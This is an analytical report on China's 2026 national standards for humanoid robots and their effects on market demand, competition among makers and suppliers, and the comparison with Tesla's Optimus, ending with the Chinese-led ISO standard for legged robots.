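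The timing also suggests that the standards did not cause the growth in shipments. World shipments rose nearly fourfold in the first half of 2026, but the benchmark tests and the identity scheme had been in use for only about a month by the end of that period. Neither makes a robot cheaper or more capable. Falling prices explain the growth better, and prices also began to fall before the standard system existed. So early on, the standards could at most have persuaded some investors and buyers that the government was serious about the industry, which its spending had already made fairly obvious.

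### Does demand match capacity?

Some investors and researchers doubt there are enough customers for all the robots China can build. "The use cases of these robots are still so limited," Chibo Tang of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners told Chan. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, said that humanoids remain expensive, fragile and dependent on orderly surroundings. She thinks factories and logistics are the most likely market, but many factories already have robotic arms that do one job well and may not need many humanoids. In 2025, China's own planning agency warned of a bubble.

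Makers' own figures give these doubts some support. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, told Chan that it had about 1,000 orders and had made a few hundred robots, but could deliver 5,000 in 2026 if enough orders came in. By the end of 2025, UBTech could build more than 6,000 robots a year, and its management has raised the 2026 target for the Walker S to 5,000. Counterpoint puts all of UBTech's humanoid deliveries in the first half at about 1,000, so the company would need roughly 4,000 more in the second half to meet that target.

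The makers reply that orders are growing and that larger volumes will lower costs, which will attract more customers. Their 2026 results support the claim about orders and show that they are selling their robots rather than stockpiling them. AgiBot's revenue in the first half was close to 2 billion yuan, compared with 1.05 billion for the whole of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

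Forecasters have also underestimated shipments. In January Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, but it raised that forecast to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000. The bank now expects 446,000 a year by 2030, and IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000 worldwide.

The forecasts about what the robots will do look less likely to come true. In its report on 2025, Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics together took 18 percent in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in little more than a year. Some sceptics wrongly expected few sales, but those who doubted that the robots would soon do much factory work have so far been mostly right.

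CAICT expects the first wave of failures and mergers to end within two to three years. Its October report found no sustainable commercial cycle yet, according to 金融界's *中国信息通信研究院人工智能研究所等发布报告，2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量超2.2万台* (2026). In such a cycle, robots would earn their users enough to buy more without state support. Repeat orders from private factories would be the best sign that the cycle had begun, but shipment figures don't separate repeat orders from first purchases.

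### Homes

Household use is further away, as committee officers Liang and Jiang warned in March. They advised people to adopt humanoids gradually and saw better prospects in dirty, dangerous and difficult jobs that people don't want.

A home-cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner with its robot, which has mechanical arms and hands and can arrange shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags. Yang Ning, a customer, told Chan it was "amazing" to watch the robot sort the shoes at her door, but she found it inefficient and too big to move around easily in a small home. An agreed test could have revealed both problems before she booked, but the service would still have needed to send the cleaner.

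## Which Chinese companies do the standards favour?

On balance, the standards probably favour large makers and suppliers that can produce a common part in volume. Common connectors should help makers that buy their parts, but tests and service rules most burden makers that sell few robots. No closure so far has a visible link to the standards, and the Chinese robotics companies that failed in 2025 and 2026 mostly ran out of money.

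### A crowded field

On 27 November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said the country had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or firms from other industries, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reported her saying that China had to prevent very similar robots from flooding the market and squeezing out research.

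The first remedy she named was for the NDRC to speed up work on industry standards and an evaluation system, and to set up mechanisms for companies to enter and leave the industry, according to Huanqiu's *国家发展改革委:建立健全具身智能行业准入和退出机制* (2025). Her word for entry, 准入, usually implies permission. So the NDRC seems to see standards partly as a way to decide who may sell robots, although humanoid makers don't appear to need a licence yet.

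In August 2026, news reports said China's market regulator had counted 116,000 new firms "in the humanoid robot field" in the first half of the year, 9.5 percent more than a year earlier (赵, 2026, *今年上半年人形机器人领域新设企业11.6万户*). Yicai's editorial cited this figure alongside the 140 or so makers of complete robots, but the two figures can't cover the same kinds of company. The regulator found only 28,000 new firms in all of high-end equipment manufacturing, which includes urban rail equipment. Even if all of those built humanoids, three quarters of the 116,000 would be doing something else, perhaps selling, renting or programming robots.

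Yicai's editorial puts the humanoid industry's 2025 revenue at more than 300 billion yuan, whereas the research firm GGII expects Chinese humanoid sales of about 10 billion yuan in 2026. Officials evidently define the field very broadly when counting both revenue and new firms, so the number of new firms is a poor guide to competition among robot makers.

Two Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoid robots. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped about 8,400 and Unitree about 5,900, together 75 percent of the 19,100 shipped worldwide, according to Smart Analytics Global figures published in TechNode. The other Chinese makers, roughly 140 of them, shipped some 4,200 in total, an average of about 30 each.

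These makers are in a price war that GGII expects to continue in 2027. Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026) gives the average prices.

| Height of robot | 2026 (yuan) | 2027 forecast (yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.2 metres | 20,000 | 18,000 | −10% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 metres | 115,000 | 110,000 | −4% |
| Over 1.6 metres | 268,000 | 234,000 | −13% |

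MERICS links such price wars to "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody earns much, and names a lack of standardisation as one of its causes. If buyers can't compare quality, makers have to compete on price. But common parts would make robots more alike, which could worsen the price war.

### Some standards open the market and others narrow it

A new company building a humanoid today has to design its own joints or adapt somebody else's. With a common connector, it could order joints and hands from a catalogue and have its engineers work on software or on one particular job. If this saved two engineers a year of work each, at 400,000 yuan a year, the company would save 800,000 yuan before its first sale.

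Tests, by contrast, favour large makers, because the cost per model is fixed. At the illustrative 500,000 yuan per model used earlier, a maker that ships 30 robots in six months would have to add about 16,700 yuan to the price of each. AgiBot would add about 300 yuan, even if it tested five models. For the small maker, the extra cost is 6 percent of the average price of a full-size robot, but more than 80 percent of the price of a small one. Makers of cheap robots for schools and hobbyists would therefore suffer most if buyers began to demand certificates.

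A test can still be worth its price to a small company with a good robot. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at CAICT, told Economic Information Daily that the June benchmark standard should keep bad products from driving out good ones. Suppose half the robots on sale are worth 200,000 yuan to a factory and the other half 80,000. If the factory can't tell them apart, it will pay no more than the average, 140,000. If a good robot costs 160,000 yuan to build, its maker loses money and leaves the market. With a trusted test result, the maker could charge up to 200,000 and, at that price, earn back the cost of the test after 13 sales.

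Tests favour large makers over small ones, but they also favour good makers, so a small maker with an excellent robot could gain overall. A well-known company needs the tests less because buyers already have some idea of what its robots can do.

| Kind of standard | Effect on a small or new maker | Who probably gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors for joints and hands | Makes entry easier | Makers that buy parts, and suppliers with room to expand |
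| Formats for training data | Makes entry easier if companies share data | Makers with little data of their own |
| Test methods and grades | Adds a cost per model but can prove quality | Good makers that buyers don't know |
| Minimum performance | Small at the present low thresholds | Established makers, if drafters raise the thresholds |
| Identity codes and lifecycle rules | Adds paperwork and duties after the sale | Makers with their own service staff |
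| After-sales service (planned) | Probably makes entry harder | Makers with repair teams across the country |

In June 2026 MIIT asked for comments on plans for the after-sales standard and for a standard on how humanoids connect to one another and to other systems, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026). A company with a few dozen customers in distant provinces would struggle to promise repairs within a day or two.

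The lifecycle specification's rule on authorised repairs may also weaken the effect of common connectors. If the robot's maker grants the authorisation, it could stop buyers from using a rival supplier's joint by refusing authorisation, even though the joint fits.

Large companies have welcomed certification, the part of the system that is most expensive for small ones. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AgiBot, told Economic Information Daily that she wanted to link standards, testing, certification and deployment into one process. Linking them makes sense, because a standard is worth little if nobody checks that companies follow it. It would also suit AgiBot, which can spread the cost of a certificate over thousands of robots.

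### Robot makers and their suppliers

Unitree has little to gain from common connectors because it makes most of its core components itself. They could even hurt the company, because its cheap joints are one of its main advantages and a rival that can buy good joints from a large supplier no longer has to match Unitree's engineering.

The standards also matter little to Unitree's current customers. Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and industry about 9 percent, according to Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026). A university that wants a robot to program does not need a certificate of factory performance. If Unitree moves further into factories, it can easily afford the tests, since its share sale in August raised about 900 million dollars (Gordon, *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*,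 2026).

Companies that assemble robots from bought parts have the most to save, since pooled orders could cut their parts bill by perhaps a quarter on generous assumptions. They may not keep the savings for long, because every competitor can buy the same joints and the price war would force them to pass much of the gain on to customers. Assemblers would then have to stand out through software, service or knowledge of a particular job. The companies best placed to profit are probably those that have good AI models and don't want to make their own gearboxes.

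Specialist suppliers would reach more customers but have less bargaining power with each one. A robot maker that has designed its hip around one supplier's joint can't switch suppliers without a redesign, so the supplier can charge more. A standard joint removes that advantage. Large suppliers can make up for the loss by selling more joints, but a small workshop that depends on custom orders may lose them to off-the-shelf parts.

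There is also a risk that few customers will want the catalogue part. GGII's general manager, Zheng Liyang, said in November that inconsistent interfaces were holding the industry back, but that companies were still taking over more stages of production themselves. Investors also seem to prefer the robot makers. GGII counted 81.8 billion yuan of investment in Chinese humanoid platforms in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 14.8 billion in components such as hands.

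### Japanese and German parts

Chinese makers still depend on foreign companies for some of the most precise parts. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. For key components such as motors, reducers, screws and sensors, a Chinese ranking that MERICS cites gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

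The new joint standard should have little direct effect on these screw suppliers, because it covers how the joint bolts to the robot and doesn't restrict which screw is used inside the joint.

Shared tests are a larger threat to the foreign suppliers over time. A maker that has used NSK screws for years takes a risk by switching, because a cheaper screw may wear out sooner. If Chinese suppliers can show results from the same wear test, switching becomes less risky and the lower price matters more. Chinese harmonic reducers already cost about half as much as imported ones, so the saving on screws could be large once Chinese screws are good enough.

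Who benefits also depends on the thresholds. A demanding precision requirement would favour Schaeffler and the Japanese companies, while an easy one lets manufacturers meet the standard with cheaper parts. The first national standards set mostly low requirements. No foreign-owned company has a seat on the MIIT committee to argue for higher ones, though foreign suppliers can comment on drafts.

### The advantage of writing the rules

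Unitree's Wang Xingxing and AgiBot's Peng Zhihui are two of the committee's five deputy chairs, so they have a say in rules that smaller rivals will have to follow if customers ask for compliance. The companies they run or helped to found ship three quarters of the world's humanoids.

Companies that help draft individual standards have a more direct influence. Dobot, a Shenzhen company best known for robotic arms that work beside people, helped draft the national standards on motion control and task operation, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026). Dobot says it has deployed more than 100,000 robots, and it sells both a legged and a wheeled humanoid. It knows a great deal about grasping objects and has a commercial interest in how a standard measures it.

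A company that helps draft a standard can benefit without doing anything improper. It learns early what the standard will require. The technical requirements series took about eighteen months, enough time to adjust a new model. The company can also suggest thresholds that its own robots already meet, or a connector close to the one it already makes. Competitors would then have to buy new tools, while the drafter could keep its old ones. It can also promote itself to customers and investors as a company that helped write the national standard.

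There is little sign so far that drafters have used the thresholds to exclude companies. Hardly any serious maker would fail the minimum walking speed of one metre a second. The connector specifications deserve more suspicion, because even a sensible choice will suit some existing products better than others. The simplest check would be to compare the dimensions in the November joint and hand standards with parts the drafters were already selling.

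There are strong reasons to let leading companies write the rules. They have built thousands of robots and know which parts break, while a panel of outsiders might set requirements that no machine can meet. E Lei told Zhuo that start-ups and users also had a say in the figures. The leaders also disagree among themselves. Unitree uses simple planetary gearboxes and many rivals use harmonic reducers, so neither group can easily write a standard for robot joints around its own design when both take part in the drafting.

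The public can also comment. MIIT collects opinions on some standards while they are still proposals, as it did in June, and in August it asked for comments on its draft national guideline. This is a safeguard, but it works better for companies with staff to spare. AgiBot can assign someone to read a long draft, while a start-up of thirty people may not notice it. By the time a full text comes out, the drafters have usually settled the main choices, and a small company that objects to the choice of connector has to persuade them to start again.

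### Is a cull under way?

MERICS thought the committee might reduce the number of companies, and Yicai expected in an editorial that unified standards would force weak ones out faster. The NDRC's plan for entry and exit rules also suggests this. But a recommended standard can make a company close only if a licence or tender requires compliance, or if many customers refuse to buy without a certificate.

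At least 29 robotics companies in China went bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating between the start of 2025 and November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026). The count covers makers of all kinds of robots, including Smorobot, which made swimming-pool cleaners and suffered from customers who paid late.

Huxiu's *一批濒临死亡机器人公司的最后挣扎* (2026) counts nearly 50 robot makers worldwide that failed or fell into serious trouble over five years, about two thirds of them in the last two years.

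Dataa Robotics was probably the most prominent failure. It had raised more than 5 billion yuan and reached a valuation of 22.3 billion, but it faced only 35.3 million in court-enforced debts when creditors sought its bankruptcy, according to a guest article in HK01, *泡沫破裂？* (2026). The company had too few paying customers and ran out of cash.

Infore Robotics, which built wheeled machines with arms, is a more interesting case for the standards. *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026) reports that in 2021 Infore won a contract worth nearly 90 million yuan to automate a light-bulb factory for Foshan Lighting. A former employee said the project combined Infore's equipment with products from several other manufacturers, and that her colleagues were at the factory almost every day trying to make the system work. Foshan Lighting argued in court that the system was two years overdue and still could not pass final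 acceptance. The court ordered Infore to repay 26.9 million yuan and remove the equipment at its own expense. Infore lost 67 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 4.33 million, and it entered bankruptcy in July 2026.

Standards didn't cause this failure, and they might have made it less likely. Common connections could have saved some of the work at the factory, and with an agreed acceptance test, both sides might have seen much earlier that the project was in trouble. If the standards work as intended, they could help some small companies survive as well as drive others out of the market.

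Financial regulators have probably put more pressure on humanoid makers in 2026 than the standards committee has. At least 12 Chinese robotics companies went public between the start of 2025 and 10 September 2026, by Gasgoo's count, and 51 were waiting to list in Hong Kong in early August. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day in Shanghai and later fell 55 percent from their peak. Regulators responded with informal instructions to hold back some humanoid listings, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026). One source said such listings were effectively frozen, while another said there was no formal ban.

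The regulators were worried about where companies' revenue came from. Some companies earn much of it from data-collection centres and from joint ventures in which local governments may supply 80 to 90 percent of the initial investment. A person close to investors estimated that some valuations would fall by 60 to 70 percent without the revenue from data-collection centres. For many makers, scrutiny of their revenue is a tougher test than the national standard for walking speed, and it is unrelated to whether their joints are compatible with other companies' robots.

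The slowdown helps companies that already have money. Unitree, UBTech and Dobot are listed, so they can sell more shares. According to Huxiu, the 20 best-funded companies took 59 percent of the 93.5 billion yuan of private investment in embodied AI in the first half of 2026, and total investment fell to 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter. A small maker may run out of cash long before it has to decide whether to pay for a test.

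GGII expects the first major shakeout in 2027 and thinks more than 15 percent of companies in the industry will close or be acquired within three years. At 15 percent, a little over 20 of the 150 makers the NDRC counted would close or be acquired and well over 100 would remain, a modest reduction for such a crowded market. Bloomberg notes that earlier Chinese booms, including bike-sharing, also ended with smaller companies being wiped out, so the number of companies would probably fall even without the standards.

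The six national standards take effect in April 2027, in the middle of the shakeout that GGII expects, so closures after that date could easily be wrongly blamed on the standards. Better evidence of their effect would be a maker that loses orders because its robot fails a common test, or one with satisfied customers that leaves the market because it can't afford the certificates.

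## How does China's approach compare with Tesla's?

Tesla builds its humanoid robot, Optimus, to its own specifications, while China is writing common rules for more than 140 makers. By late 2026 Chinese companies had delivered tens of thousands of humanoids, and Tesla had delivered none to outside customers. That gap is poor evidence that common standards help, because China was already far ahead before it had any. The two approaches also overlap, since Unitree makes most of its own core parts, much as Tesla wants to, and Tesla probably still needs Chinese suppliers to keep its costs down.

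### How the foreign press framed the release

In March 2026 the Spanish-language newspaper La Opinión compared the standards with Tesla's humanoid efforts and stressed that China was making common rules before the market fully existed.

The Argentine business daily El Cronista argues in *China da nuevo impulso a su robot valley para dominar el sector* that China plans to set the standard at home, expand production around it, and then export it as a de facto standard that foreign companies would follow because it had become common. The article also compares the price of Unitree's cheapest G1, 13,500 dollars, with an estimated 20,000 dollars or more for Optimus. That comparison is skewed in Unitree's favor because the G1 is a small robot, while Tesla is designing Optimus for factory work.

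Marina Zhang (2026) argued in The Diplomat on 13 March that China was trying to move the AI race from models in the cloud to machines in the physical economy. She began with humanoids performing martial arts on Chinese television at the Spring Festival and the German chancellor's visit to Unitree a few days later.

Many of the plain news reports contain little original reporting. Humanoid Guide's *China Sets National Standards for Humanoid Robotics* names Xinhua as its source. It calls the standard system a "formal regulatory framework", which is too strong for a non-binding document. A Moldovan report by Shikirliyskaya, *China Introduces National Standards for Humanoid Robotics and AI*, follows Xinhua's wording almost phrase by phrase. TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) relies on the state broadcaster. Agreement among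 these reports therefore doesn't mean that several journalists checked the claims.

Robotics and Automation News (2026) linked the standards to Tesla through safety, citing a technician who was hurt at the company's Fremont factory in July 2023. He was working on an industrial robot, so the accident shows that heavy machines can injure people, but buyers can't use it to judge humanoids.

The contest between China and Tesla was a popular news story before the standards existed. In November 2025, the Los Angeles Times published *China's humanoid robots are steps ahead of Musk's* (Yang, 2025). At the start of 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Vision in Sight* (2026) similarly suggested that Chinese firms might beat Tesla. This earlier coverage may be why some newspapers treated the standards, a list of mostly unwritten documents, as a move against Tesla.

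### Where Optimus stands

Tesla is now making the third version of Optimus. It stopped building its Model S and Model X cars in early May 2026 and switched their part of the Fremont factory to making the robot. Robot output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information that Lambert (2026) summarises in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. As a rough estimate, a steady 300 a week from the start of August to the end of November would come to 5,000 robots.

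In October Tesla announced that production had begun on the high-volume line at Fremont. Hu's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (2026) reports that Tesla called the robots made there the first of production quality and said it had shown that the manufacturing process suited a commercial product. This claim is more about the factory than the robot. Lambert writes that the version Tesla plans to sell still has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla labelled the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target.

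Tesla keeps most of its robots inside the company for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work in supervised areas and are programmed for particular tasks. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) said that the first robots from the new lines would go to the "Optimus Academy", where they practise tasks to produce training data.

The hand is the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to build. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in October that its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. An engineer on the call added that the robot's custom gears were not yet reliable enough. The Information had also found misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that could not maintain quality at high volume.

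Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then begin deliveries to other companies, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. AllMind's *This "Magnificent Seven" Stock Has a Secret Weapon for 2026* gives an expected price of $20,000 to $30,000 and a plan to sell to the public before the end of 2027. The October schedule is more modest because it mentions only companies.

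Tesla has missed targets for Optimus before. In January 2025, it said it aimed to build several thousand that year (Fortune, 2025), and Musk also predicted 5,000. TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026) says Tesla probably did not reach 5,000. The same article reports that Tesla planned to start its first production line before the end of 2026, which it did.

| Target | Position by early December 2026 |
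|---|---|
| Several thousand robots in 2025 | Probably missed |
| First production line running before the end of 2026 | Met |
| Line able to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| Public sales before the end of 2027 | Tesla now speaks of deliveries to companies around that date |
| One million robots a year at Fremont | Most of the line installed, full speed at least a year away |

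Meeting the target of a million robots a year would require making about 20,000 a week, dozens of times the August rate. Tesla is also building a factory in Texas with a long-term capacity of 10 million a year. Musk called that figure aspirational in July and warned that output would rise slowly at first because many of the parts are new.

### AgiBot's 10,000th robot

AgiBot delivered its 10,000th robot in late March 2026, according to Shimabukuro (2026), a blog post written with the help of an AI model. The post describes growth from 1,000 robots to 10,000 within three months, which conflicts with El Cronista's report that AgiBot made more than 5,000 robots in 2025. The three months more likely cover only the growth from 5,000 to 10,000.

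AgiBot calls these machines "general-purpose embodied robots", a category that may be wider than humanoids. Smart Analytics Global credits the company with about 8,400 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, or roughly 320 a week. Tesla's reported output in August was in the same range. The gap between the two companies in how fast they can build robots may therefore be smaller than it looks in the shipment tables, which may leave out robots that a maker keeps for itself.

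The difference in sales is much larger. AgiBot earned close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of the year, while Tesla had not yet delivered Optimus to an outside customer. The market research firm TrendForce, quoted in the same blog post, took AgiBot's growth as a sign of a shift "from trial adoption to real demand". Some of that growth surely reflects real demand, but most humanoids still went to research, performances and government data centres. Many Chinese robots therefore do the same kind of work as those in Tesla's Academy, and the main difference is that outside customers have paid for them.

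AgiBot produced its 10,000th robot a month after China released the standard system and before the first individual standard under it came out. The company must have designed and ordered the parts for most of those robots well before February, so its success is evidence of what a fast-growing Chinese maker could do without common standards.

### One company's rules and an industry's rules

Tesla's engineers can change the wrist, motors and software together to make a stronger hand, without having to get rivals to agree or wait for a committee. They also don't have to share what they have learned about why hands break, which may be the most valuable knowledge in the industry right now.

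A common connector would do little for a company like Tesla, which designs its own hand and so has only one fitting to do. It would help more when robot makers buy hands from outside suppliers. If ten makers might each buy from any of ten suppliers, there are 100 possible pairs, and without a common connector each pair may need its own fitting work. With one, each of the 20 companies adapts its product once. China's standards mainly solve a problem that Tesla has avoided by doing the design work itself.

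But Tesla has to pay for all of that work. It spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, Hu reports, and planned more than $25 billion of capital spending for the year. Both figures include spending on cars, chips, batteries and robotaxis, but few robot start-ups could afford even a small fraction of either.

Tesla also has to get the design right. Most of its production line at Fremont, meant to build a million robots a year, is already in place while parts of the robot are still changing. Early standards are usually criticised for locking in a design too soon, and a factory full of specialised machines carries the same risk. Tesla can correct a mistake without anyone else's approval, but it has to pay for the new tools alone.

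China's advantage is that it has many attempts under way. If ten makers each had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a good design for a hand, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Tesla alone would need a 65 percent chance to match that. Real companies copy one another and buy from the same suppliers, so ten makers are worth fewer than ten independent attempts. A standard that pushed them all towards the same kind of hand would reduce the number further, but one that fixed only the connector would help other companies adopt a good hand quickly once one of them had invented it.

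Tesla's comments on car regulation suggest which robot standards it might accept. On the July call, Tesla executive Lars Moravy complained about state rules on self-driving cars that prescribe a solution, and said he preferred rules that set a goal and let companies decide how to reach it (Tesla, 2026). By that reasoning, Tesla would object little to China's thresholds for walking and grasping, but much more to a required joint or plug.

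Neither side follows its model strictly. The Chinese companies Unitree and Robot Era develop most of their hardware themselves, a strategy close to Tesla's. Tesla designs Optimus's circuit boards but has suppliers make them, and it relies on Samsung and TSMC for chips and Micron for memory. Karn Budhiraj, another Tesla executive, said on the call that suppliers were also investing in moulded metal parts and flexible circuits for the robot. He said Tesla brings work in-house when it can't find a good partner. Musk expects the fourth version, planned for Texas, to depend much less on outside companies.

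"With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk told investors. He contrasted the robot with electric cars, for which Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. By contrast, Guo Tao, the consultant who spoke to China Daily, said more than half of the core components in Chinese humanoids can come from the electric-car industry. The difference is probably partly because Tesla wants a hand as capable as a person's and has designed its own gears, while many Chinese makers sell simpler robots that can use parts already in production. It is probably also because most suppliers of those parts are in China.

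### Tesla's Chinese parts

Morgan Stanley estimates in the third volume of its *Robot Almanac* that Optimus would cost about 46,000 dollars to make with Chinese parts and 131,000 without them. This widely repeated estimate is for the second version of Optimus, so the cost of the robot Tesla makes now may be quite different.

The 131,000 dollar estimate is nearly three times the 46,000 dollar one. This fits another Morgan Stanley estimate, quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050*, that Chinese suppliers sell many key components at about a third of the Western price. If every Chinese part tripled in price, those parts would have to make up about 92 percent of the 46,000 dollars for the total to reach 131,000. Either the bank assumed that almost the whole robot came from China, or it expected some parts to cost far more than three times as much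 elsewhere. The higher estimate is also for a sudden break with Chinese suppliers. Over several years, Tesla could shrink the gap by training suppliers in other countries or redesigning parts around what they make well.

Even so, the dependence seems real. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids*, which summarises a report from April 2025, found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries. Nearly every humanoid developer in the world needed critical parts from China or elsewhere in Asia. Shimabukuro adds that Chinese limits on rare-earth exports delayed Optimus in the spring of 2026. This is plausible because motors need rare-earth magnets, but the blog is a weak source. In July, Musk attributed the expected slow start to the parts being new.

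The cost of 46,000 dollars is also well above Tesla's target price. To sell Optimus for 30,000 dollars without a loss, Tesla would have to cut that cost by 35 percent, and for 20,000 dollars by 57 percent. Higher production volume could deliver much of that cut. On the learning curve used earlier for actuators, cost halves once Tesla has made about 8.6 times as many robots. Starting from 5,000 robots, Tesla would reach that point at 43,000, which is less than half a year's output at 2,000 a week. The target price is therefore not absurd, provided that Tesla can keep buying cheap parts and customers want that many robots.

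Because of this dependence, the standards could also help Tesla, so it is misleading to treat them as a Chinese weapon against it. If common joints and tests make Chinese suppliers larger and cheaper, Tesla could be one of their customers. It would gain less than a Chinese maker that buys the catalogue part, because Tesla orders parts to its own designs, but it would still benefit from a supplier with better machines and more practice. American trade rules could prevent Tesla from using these suppliers.

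### Who leads in software

Several observers give China the lead in hardware and the United States the lead in software. Morgan Stanley thought American and European companies kept an edge in AI software and in making complete systems work. The experts Yang consulted in late 2025 said China was ahead in the number of robots delivered and America in the quality of the robots it had demonstrated. According to MERICS, Chinese humanoid makers depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, even as they replace foreign hardware.

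Tesla's progress does not clearly show that America leads in humanoid robots. Musk said in July that no humanoid, including Tesla's, could do general tasks, though he said Tesla's would be the first. He dismissed the robots in impressive online videos as preprogrammed or remote-controlled. In October Tesla was still having problems with the basic design of its AI. Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, an American company owned by Hyundai, are at least as far along.

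Tesla has a promising plan for collecting training data. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI work, described four sources on the July call: observations of Tesla's factory workers, a smaller set of careful demonstrations, internet data of people doing tasks, and robots that practise and learn from their own successes and failures. Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for that practice. These robots would have the same hands and sensors and record everything in one format, so the company would not need a data standard.

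China is trying to reach a similar scale by having companies share data. If ten Chinese makers each had 1,000 robots collecting data, and a rival's data were worth a tenth as much as a company's own, as assumed earlier, pooling would give each maker the equivalent of 1,900 robots. Tesla would get the full value of the data from 10,000 identical robots. If better models made a rival's data worth half as much as a company's own, each Chinese maker would have the equivalent of 5,500 robots. MIIT's November data standard can help with formats and labels, but most of the improvement would have to come from AI that can handle different robot bodies. A large maker such as AgiBot could also reach a similar scale alone if its customers agreed to send back their robots' data.

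Musk has named China as Tesla's main competition in humanoid robots, but in October he claimed that nobody was close to Tesla. Both claims could be true if he meant China's factories in the first and Tesla's unfinished design in the second, though buyers have no good way to check either. Musk promised a video within a month or two showing Optimus doing things nobody had programmed it to do.

Testing Optimus, AgiBot's G2 and XPeng's Iron on the same unfamiliar tasks in the same laboratory would give much better evidence of who leads in software than any count of robots built. China's June benchmark standard already offers a method for this, and it does not require the robots to be Chinese.

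## Could the Chinese standards shape markets abroad?

The Chinese standards could influence foreign markets, mainly if China gets its methods into international standards. Chinese experts have already led work on the first international standard for legged robots. Meeting a Chinese standard does not give a robot access to the European or American market, because the EU applies its own safety law and the United States now blocks most new foreign-built humanoids, whatever tests they have passed.

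### Exports carry company designs so far

Exports can spread a standard without any government adopting it. A German factory with twenty Chinese humanoids will need replacement robot hands, and if China's suppliers all use the same connector, the cheapest replacements will have it. A German company that makes robot hands and wants the factory's business then has a reason to use that connector too.

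IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that China exports enough humanoids for its standards to shape markets abroad. Chinese companies apparently made 95 percent of the nearly 25,000 robots shipped, and customers in China took 77.9 percent. If those customers bought only Chinese robots, about 4,300 Chinese humanoids went abroad, more than three quarters of those sold outside China. Marina Zhang writes that Chinese robots are gaining ground in Southeast Asian factories, and argues that such exports also take Chinese technical standards into new markets. The research group Omdia said in the Associated Press article *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) that Chinese makers also see Europe as a key market.

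So far, these robots have mostly used their makers' own designs abroad. MIIT's standards for joints and hands came out only in mid-November. Unitree's design may have the best chance of becoming common. In June the American chip company Nvidia presented a humanoid reference design that uses a Unitree body and that other developers can copy. If foreign developers already build around Unitree's connectors, the company has little reason to replace them with the committee's.

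Exporters also adapt when a foreign market has its own rules. Chinese electric cars sold in Europe have European charging sockets because their drivers need to use local chargers. A robot's wrist connector doesn't have to fit any public equipment, so exporters can keep the Chinese one. Chinese connectors could spread more easily than the Chinese charging plug did, if foreign authorities allow the robots to be imported.

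### The first international standard for legged robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published its first standard for legged robots, which include humanoids and robot dogs. Chinese experts led the drafting of the standard, which is part of a series on measuring the performance of service robots. According to the state broadcaster's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026), the tests cover stairs, slopes and obstacles as well as flat ground. They also assess how well a robot perceives its surroundings and makes decisions during a task such as inspection or search and rescue.

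Qiao Bo, who convened the ISO study group on legged robots, said in Economic Daily's *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026) that a shared method should reduce duplicate tests in cross-border trade. The article adds that Chinese makers can now design to the international standard from the start, which should shorten certification abroad.

Chinese organisations were using the methods before ISO published them. The World Humanoid Robot Games used them for scoring, and China's CR certification scheme for robots included some of the measurements. This gave Chinese makers and laboratories practice that most foreign rivals lacked. The project team also filed international patent applications on the main test techniques and equipment. If a laboratory can't run the tests without these techniques or equipment, it may have to pay for a licence. Under ISO's policy, holders of such essential patents should offer licences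 on reasonable terms, which limits this advantage. An application also does not prove that the patent is essential.

The February standard system probably had little to do with this success. MIIT's committee was only eight months old when Chinese media reported the ISO standard on 1 September, and international standards usually take years.

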